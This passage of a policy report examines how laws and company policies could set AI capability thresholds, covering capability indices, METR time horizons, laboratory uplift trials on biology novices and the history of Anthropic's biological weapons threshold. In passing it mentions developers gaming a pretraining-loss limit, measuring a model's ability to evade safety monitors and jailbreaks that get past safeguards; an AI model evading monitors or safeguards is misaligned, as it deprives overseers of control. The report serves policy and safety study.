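where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take a model with a capability of 2 and two benchmarks with a slope of 2. It should score about 88% on the one with difficulty 1 and about 12% on the one with difficulty 3. A computer searches for the numbers that best fit all the results at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared, as long as enough other models link their tests together.

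The scale places WinoGrande, an old commonsense test, at zero, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 a year. A law could set its threshold at 1.77 and keep it there as new benchmarks replace old ones. Neither a GPQA percentage nor Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula allows this.

This deals with saturation, but leaked answers and faulty questions still affect the result. The scale also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places from images, and it could similarly misjudge a model that is unusually good at virology. Splitting one benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, so whoever maintains the list of benchmarks has some influence over which models are above the threshold. Because the method estimates everything together, new results for other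 models can shift a model's number even when the model itself hasn't changed.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. The data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. For comparison, o1 and o3 are only 6.5 points apart on Anthropic's internal version of the index, which may not match Epoch's point for point. If a legal threshold fell within a range that wide, it would probably lead to a dispute over whether the model had crossed it.

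Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. This is a serious problem for claims that progress has doubled, and for any rule that would raise a threshold by a set amount each year. It is not a problem for a fixed threshold, which only requires the measure to put models in the right order.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

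METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to grasp. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers predict these horizons fairly well. Their conversion formula gives about seven minutes for GPT-4o and three hours for GPT-5.

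*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons have since grown to about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. METR has struggled to build tasks long enough to keep up. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in November METR added much longer ones.

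The human times are uncertain too. For some tasks, everyone who tried failed, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainties like these. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would cross a given threshold more than four months earlier or later.

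*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people from two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

A one-week horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any week-long job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with internal figures from two companies, all for an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The companies measured different, messier work, so the gap doesn't show that METR made a mistake, but a legislator who read "one week" literally would be badly misled.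 METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Anthropic's proposal of December 2026

Pretraining loss, the measure that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested for common limits, avoids some of these problems because it needs no exam questions. It was also still falling quickly in 2026. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than in 2022–2025.

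Pachocki hoped that the measure would allow comparisons between developers, but OpenAI calculates loss on its own private code, and Anthropic uses different data and units. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, also used OpenAI's figures to show that loss can miss large differences in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a lower loss of 0.876. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

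Developers could also get around the limit. Kaplan argues that changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers could instead put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't capture and which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a loss limit but would still accept one as part of a wider scheme.

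Kaplan proposes tracking loss, the finished model's score on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models, which may be a company's most capable. The index would still have all the weaknesses of a common scale. The scheme is meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, so it would need other tests to assess biological weapons risk.

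### A line drawn in 2024

A law passed in September 2024 that applied to any model scoring at least 70% on GPQA-diamond, roughly the level of OpenAI's expert panel, would have covered o1 and almost nothing else at the time. Eleven months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a free model that can run on a good laptop and scored about 71%. Today the law would cover every leading model and many small ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years, though their estimates for different families of models ranged from no fall to fiftyfold.

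If the law was meant to pick out the most advanced models, as the EU's definition does, it would have stopped working within about a year. But if it was meant to mark a level of danger, and 70% really was the point at which a model gave novices serious help, then the laptop model is as dangerous as o1 was, and the law is right to cover it. The test would only have to be accurate near 70%, so it wouldn't matter that the best models now cluster above 90%. Leaked questions would be a serious problem, however, because they could raise a weak model's score above 70%.

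The duty triggered by the threshold would be harder to keep. A government institute could have spent thirty days examining o1 before its release, but it could not do that for every small model that now scores 70%. And once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies.

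## Measuring whether AI helps novices do laboratory work

The imaginary law with the 70% threshold depends on somebody knowing how much a model with that score helps a novice. The direct way to find out is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them AI models and count how many in each group succeed. Active Site, an American nonprofit, did this in the summer of 2025, in the largest and longest trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

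### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI and could then attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

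Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could make anything dangerous. They gave each participant a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Before the trial began, the organisers publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Some of the success rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

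| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift in points (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
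| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences had a P value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

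The cell-growing task came closest to showing a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of tests, so one result like this could easily arise by chance, even though it looks like a real benefit.

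After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's overall ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For a task that 10% of novices complete using the internet, that would mean about 14% complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%.

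The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. A law that refers to "substantial help" would have to specify whether getting further without finishing counts.

Even a direct measurement needs pass marks. The trial's organisers had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the yield originally required for the virus task. After the trial, but before learning which group had done better, they cut the required yield to a fifth. They had a good reason and disclosed the change, but if a legal duty had depended on the result, lawyers would have argued about the change for months.

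### Nine finishers

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group, which had no AI. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed thirteen in total, against the internet group's five, for the difference to be statistically significant.

The organisers had expected more people to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. Groups of 75 are large enough to detect a difference of that size. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including specialists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

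A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

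Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula and lowers the required sample to about 340 people per group. The trial had 76 per group. For it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the AI group's true success rate would have had to be about 20%, three times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

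The trial could therefore detect an uplift of about 13 points, but the hypothetical risk limit in the first section was only 5 points. Future trials may need to be even larger. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they did so in 2030. Distinguishing 11% from 6.6% would take about 650 people per group.

### Much larger gains at a computer

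Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without.

The 4.16 is an odds ratio, though. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy actually rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large increase, with accuracy up 12 points to roughly three and a half times its starting level.

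On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI still scored lower than the experts, 25.3% compared with 32.5%.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of problems, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The organisers had given everyone the research paper that those problems were based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, since it could no longer help by finding the right source.

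The study has its own weaknesses. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, so the main result depends heavily on how they used AI. A few participants also noticed that questions from two of the tests were available online.

Both studies can still be right. They used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference. Small samples don't fully explain it either. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing Active Site's core tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, but the trial's results are hard to reconcile with a completion rate above about 17%.

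A bottleneck could explain it. Suppose that success requires both a correct plan and good technique. AI raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 20% to 60%, but only one novice in ten has good enough technique, with or without AI. The share who succeed then triples from 2% to 6%, but this is an uplift of only 4 percentage points, and a trial would need about 370 people per group to detect it.

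Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. They want evaluators to measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. Working scientists seem to have an experience similar to the novices'. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

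### Was the problem technique or bad advice?

Many people took the Active Site result as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, know-how that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down. Participants' reports support this interpretation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

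Bad advice also played a part. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research organisation. They looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a list. AI should have been good at this step because it requires only computation.

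The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Twelve of them completed the task, which made technique look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right choices, since people who chose wrongly might also have been clumsier.

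Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift, even if novices' physical skill has not improved. Physical skill may also matter less as laboratories automate. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by o4-mini, a 2025 model.

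The result of an uplift trial also depends on how people use the model, so it could change as the public gets better at using AI, even if the model stays the same. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On one test the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%, so the novices must have been ignoring correct answers or failing to get them from the models.

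### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four.

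Each group had one more success on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without, although the paper reports three without. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the totals are weak evidence of what novices can do alone.

The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use audio and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests at all, because people vary too much and the groups will nearly always be too small. They would instead record in detail where people succeed and fail, and let everyone attempt each stage even after failing the previous one.

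Detailed notes on participants' work are useful for understanding how AI helps. In the Active Site trial, people who couldn't grow cells could not attempt the virus task, so the low success rate on that task partly reflects an earlier failure. But a developer and a regulator could read the same notes and disagree about whether the AI helped substantially.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

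Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong group to test. People with training are much closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, so AI would give some of them that ability first. By the time a trial shows that undergraduates can finish the work, trained people may have been able to do so for a year or more. Trained people can also spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which the novices often couldn't.

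Most of the evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from written planning tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Later models seem to help more. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. This difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

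The number of potential attackers matters as well as their skill. In the first section's invented example, novices made 0.02 serious attempts a year, and 5 points of uplift added a risk of one in 1,000. Suppose that trained people make only a quarter as many attempts, but that AI raises their chance of success by 20 points. They add the same risk:

0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001

A rule that tested only novices or only experts would miss the danger posed by the other group, and no one knows how much of the danger comes from each.

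Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. They expect states and similarly well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms, but add that it could matter more for these groups to improve slightly.

The critics are right that a reassuring result for novices doesn't show that a model is safe when trained people use it. Testing novices is still useful. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 concerned "non-experts", so novices were the relevant group for it. They are also easier to recruit than experts, and success is easier to define for them. If a regulator could test only one more group, biology graduates with some laboratory experience would probably be the most informative. They know enough to notice bad advice, and there are many more of them than there are virologists.

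Any rule would also have to define "novice". Half of Active Site's participants were studying biological sciences, and every participant had a fully equipped laboratory. An amateur in a garage would first have to find the equipment and materials, a step the trial did not include.

### Trials are slower than model releases

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, described the work in an essay for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions ($2.9 million), but more than the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million). Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Righetti thinks finding people who can organise such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money.

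A trial large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would cost about $10.7 million at the same cost per participant, though the actual total should be lower because many of the costs are fixed. A government or a leading AI company could easily afford one such trial, but running one for every model would be far too expensive.

Time is the harder problem, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the trial ran for eight weeks. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result mostly describes older models. The result was published in February 2026, six months after the last session.

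Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every release. The 70% pass mark in the first section relies on an untested link between test scores and uplift. These trials would measure that link, and a regulator could adjust the mark after each one.

The link between scores and uplift would be weak at first. Active Site's estimate of uplift on the core tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points, and one trial gives only one data point relating scores to uplift. More and larger trials would help, as long as the cheaper tests don't saturate in the meantime.

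The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if the next trial finds that AI helps novices, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. Righetti recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

### What a regulator could have decided

A regulator would first need to know how much uplift is too much, and a survey by Parry and colleagues offers a rough answer. They asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% finished without it.

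The forecasters therefore associated 20 points of uplift with four extra chances in 1,000. If the relationship is a straight line, one extra chance in 1,000 corresponds to 5 points, which happens to match the invented limit in the first section. This figure is based only on an average of opinions, and the middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, but a regulator could at least explain where it came from.

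With a limit of 5 points, whether the Active Site result triggers the duty depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that uplift exceeds 5 points, the duty doesn't apply, because the best estimate is slightly below zero. If the developer has to show that uplift is less than 5 points, the duty does apply, because the 95% interval extends to 6.9. More data would narrow the interval, but lawmakers still have to choose who bears the burden.

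Even the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range corresponds to an uplift of about 7 points, so a law that covered help with biological knowledge or planning would have applied to mid-2025 models. If the law instead referred to making a weapon, it would be much harder to justify delaying a release on this evidence. The regulator would have to argue that better answers at a computer lead to more success in the laboratory, and the developer would respond by citing the Active Site trial.

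The Los Alamos pilot is too small to support a decision about any model, though it could help a regulator design a better trial. The expert results justify asking Anthropic for the plans and the marking scheme, so that independent specialists can regrade the plans. Those results don't show whether a model has passed a limit, because nobody has set one for experts.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is relevant to how long any of these decisions should last. Active Site published its analysis plan and code, and outside researchers could check its conclusions against the participants' notebooks. The researchers did not dispute how many people had finished. But a regulator who cleared new models in February because novices failed in 2025 would have had good reason by November to order another trial.

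## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has had an outcome threshold for biological weapons since September 2023, longer than any other AI company. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes voluntary promises about the safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, so Anthropic's difficulties are probably not unique.

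The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covers ordinary precautions, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 adds filters that check users' messages and the model's answers in real time, and much stronger protection against criminals or terrorists stealing the model. A model that crosses the biological threshold needs Level 3 safeguards.

### How the wording changed

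| Version | Main wording | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | To pause training or delay release until the stronger safeguards were ready |
| October 2024 | The model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to get and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | To apply the stronger safeguards unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold |
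| May 2025 | Same main text, with details in an appendix | Same |
| July 2026 | Nearly the same, but only for chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | To keep the existing safeguards and publish regular risk reports |

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) measured the increase in risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline, for much the same reason Koessler and colleagues gave for not counting competitors' expected systems.

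Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of those a model might help. The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) adds that these people start without specialist expertise but have funding and up to a year. It compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

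A fixed baseline makes an outcome threshold more durable. With one, the new model's uplift in the first section's example would have stayed at 12 points instead of falling to 4. But nobody can give a comparison group the internet of 2023, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

The 2025 text is also inconsistent. The main table refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped someone produce a pathogen but not spread it would cross the appendix's threshold but might not cross the table's, a difference that could decide a case if the text were law.

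### Tests that could only clear a model

Anthropic relied heavily on rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so a low score is enough to place it below the threshold. A model with a high score may still be unable to guide the novice, who needs more than textbook knowledge.

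Some invented numbers show how such a test stops working. Say that a new model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, and that a model above it passes the test 99% of the time. Among early models below the threshold, only 5% pass. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is then:

0.10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

Later models know far more, and 80% of those below the threshold pass too:

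0.10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

A pass now barely changes the original estimate of 10%. A failure would still be very reassuring, but few new models fail.

The 2023 policy allowed for tests of increasing difficulty. Anthropic might start with multiple-choice questions and run more thorough tests only if a model did well. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase. Anthropic set a pass mark of half of a list of tasks for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but it set no pass mark for biology.

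The safety margin proved too hard to measure. An October 2024 review, included in Anthropic's list of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought this had probably made little difference, but weak elicitation is especially serious in a rule-out test because it can lower the score, and a low score clears the model.

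The 2024 version dropped both the sixfold margin and the requirement to specify tests in advance. It instead put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to make a case that each model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

In practice, this made Level 3 safeguards mandatory once Anthropic could no longer show that a model was safe enough without them, whether or not the model could help a novice. In another footnote to Version 2.2, the company warned that this might happen well before models were demonstrably close to the threshold.

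### The May 2025 decision

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model with Level 3 safeguards. As evidence for this decision, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks related to weapons, and that some of the outside experts who tested it said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

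These comparisons show that Opus 4 was more capable than other models, but not how much it would help a science graduate make a weapon, which is what the threshold is about. Anthropic also kept its detailed attack scenarios secret to avoid encouraging misuse, which was sensible but left outsiders with little to check.

Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, and that it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". OpenAI later made a similar decision about one of its models.

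An outsider can't tell whether Opus 4 met the trigger for Level 3 or Anthropic acted early. The policy required Level 3 if Anthropic had tried to clear the model and failed. But the company described its decision as something the policy allowed, and said it had decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, had also narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider working for a foreign state. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using jailbreaks (prompts that get past the model's safeguards), rather than a few employees stealing the model. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold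 about novices, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure how much biological risk its models posed. When it announced a rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. Such trials, like Active Site's, are too slow to keep up with new releases.

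Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now admitted that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A company can take on a burden because it suspects a danger, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor to do the same.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the biological threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its existing Level 3 protections. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals, on which it publicly grades its own progress.

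Besides ambiguity, Anthropic blamed the rewrite on a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND, which considers its own top standard for protecting models against theft "currently not possible". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

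Version 3.0 also introduced a separate threshold for novel weapons, covering models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold three months later. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, it covers models that can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists who could develop such a weapon, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new wording requires more ability from the model. A model that made experts much faster without replacing any of them might have crossed the February threshold but would not cross the July one.

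### Did vaguer wording make Anthropic less accountable?

Critics say it did, since nobody can hold a company to a word like "significantly". Other companies have the same problem. A December 2025 assessment of company frameworks found that "material uplift", another common phrase, was left undefined.

The criticism is only partly right about biology, because the biological threshold never had a number to remove. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged disagreement over "what increase in risk is meaningful". In 2025 it said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The list may be more precise than the public wording, but the public can't use it to challenge a decision.

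*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests defining the thresholds as yearly levels of risk, before counting any safeguards. If a company set its Level 4 threshold at one in 10,000, for example, its Level 3 threshold would be 100 times lower, at one in a million. A regulator could then compare companies.

Measuring such a small risk would be another matter. With the first section's invented figure of 0.02 serious attempts a year, an added risk of one in a million allows very little uplift:

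0.000001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points

If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 300 million people in each group, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section. The company would therefore have to estimate the uplift by judgment, and people would argue about that estimate instead of the meaning of "significantly".

The critics have a stronger case on Anthropic's promises. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also complain that the company still largely evaluates itself. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report and the model it covers has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore cross either biological threshold without triggering a compulsory review, although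 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request one.

Even so, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. An escape clause in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive duties. They think it is better to admit this than to retain a commitment the company would not follow, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards.

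This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it gives a regulator little to copy. If a company will admit to crossing a threshold only when the consequences are minor, a law that imposes expensive duties can't rely on the company's own admission.

### Acting under doubt

The threshold's wording has lasted best. Its phrase about people with basic technical backgrounds has remained since October 2024, partly because Anthropic never had to say how much help counted as significant. The quick tests were useful only until models could pass them. The Level 3 safeguards are still in place, but Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

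Safeguards can be worth applying before the evidence is clear. If a model has a 12% chance of being above the threshold, as in the earlier calculation, they are worth applying when their drawbacks amount to less than 12% of the harm they would prevent if the model were dangerous. Filters for a narrow range of biology questions should easily meet that condition, since Anthropic expected them to add only moderate computing costs and can exempt vetted researchers whose legitimate work they would block. The May 2025 decision therefore looks sound, even if Opus 4 was never dangerous.

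A long pause costs a company much more, so a company facing one would have a strong incentive to argue that the chance was 2% rather than 12%. A developer that offers its models for download can't filter how people use them, so even the May 2025 precaution could prevent it from releasing a model at all.

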